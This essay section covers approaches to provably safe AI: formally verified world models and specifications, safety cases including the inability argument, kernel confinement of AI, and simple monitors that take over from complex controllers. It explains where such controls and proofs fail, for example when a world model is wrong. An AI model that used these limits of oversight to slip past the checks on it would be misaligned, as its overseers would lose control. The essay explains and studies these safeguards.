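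### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes to combine complex AI with proofs that a computer can check. The proposal has three parts besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right.

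The proof may also give only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For example, suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay at or below 80°C. According to the world model, the heater warms the tank by at most 2 degrees a minute. If the tank is at 70°C and the AI proposes running the heater for t minutes, the verifier checks that 70 + 2t ≤ 80 and allows up to 5 minutes. This check is equally easy whether the AI has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and nobody has to understand how the AI chose its plan.

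Suppose the heater actually warms the tank by 3 degrees a minute when the tank is half empty, so that five minutes of heating brings it to 85°C. The proof would still be correct about the model, but it would not have protected anyone. This was Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that nobody has models of people, living things or societies that are accurate enough for proofs about the harms that matter most.

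Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a model may include its own uncertainty. If it allowed for any heating rate from 1 to 4 degrees a minute, the verifier would permit only 2.5 minutes of heating. But with enough uncertainty, the verifier would reject every useful plan. The specification can also contain errors. The seL4 team found about 150 in theirs while trying to prove that the code matched it. Developers who write a specification of harm to society may have nothing as precise as code to compare it with.

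Progress since 2024 has been fastest on the proofs. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. On an older set of problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. AI may therefore make proofs like seL4's much less work. But people supplied the specifications, and the programs were far simpler than a model of society. ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into developing the approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed.

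### Short safety arguments for complex systems

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case written before training can't rely on tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on the developer's precautions and on predictions of what the model will be able to do.

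A long safety case can hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

Some complex systems do allow short arguments for their safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the inability argument, that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument requires no knowledge of the model's goals or inner workings, but it does require tests that reveal everything the model can do, and it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

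Another option is to confine the complex part. In a US military research programme, Boeing engineers used the seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter. Attackers who were given control of the camera's software couldn't use it to reach the flight controls. The engineers didn't need to show that the camera software was free of flaws, because they relied on the kernel to contain it. A kernel can likewise limit which files and networks an AI can reach. But a useful AI has to produce output, such as advice or code, and a kernel can't determine what will happen when people act on it.

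Engineers can also have a simple system supervise a complex one, as Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A small program watches a few measurements and hands control to a simple, well-tested controller before the machine leaves the range of states from which that controller can recover. The safety argument then covers the small program, the simple controller and the limits of that range, however complicated the main controller is.

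This could work for an AI that runs the chemical tank, because temperature and pressure show when the tank is approaching danger, and switching off the heater is a safe response. It would be much harder for an AI that advises a government, because nobody knows which few measurements would show that its advice had become dangerous, or which simple system could take over.
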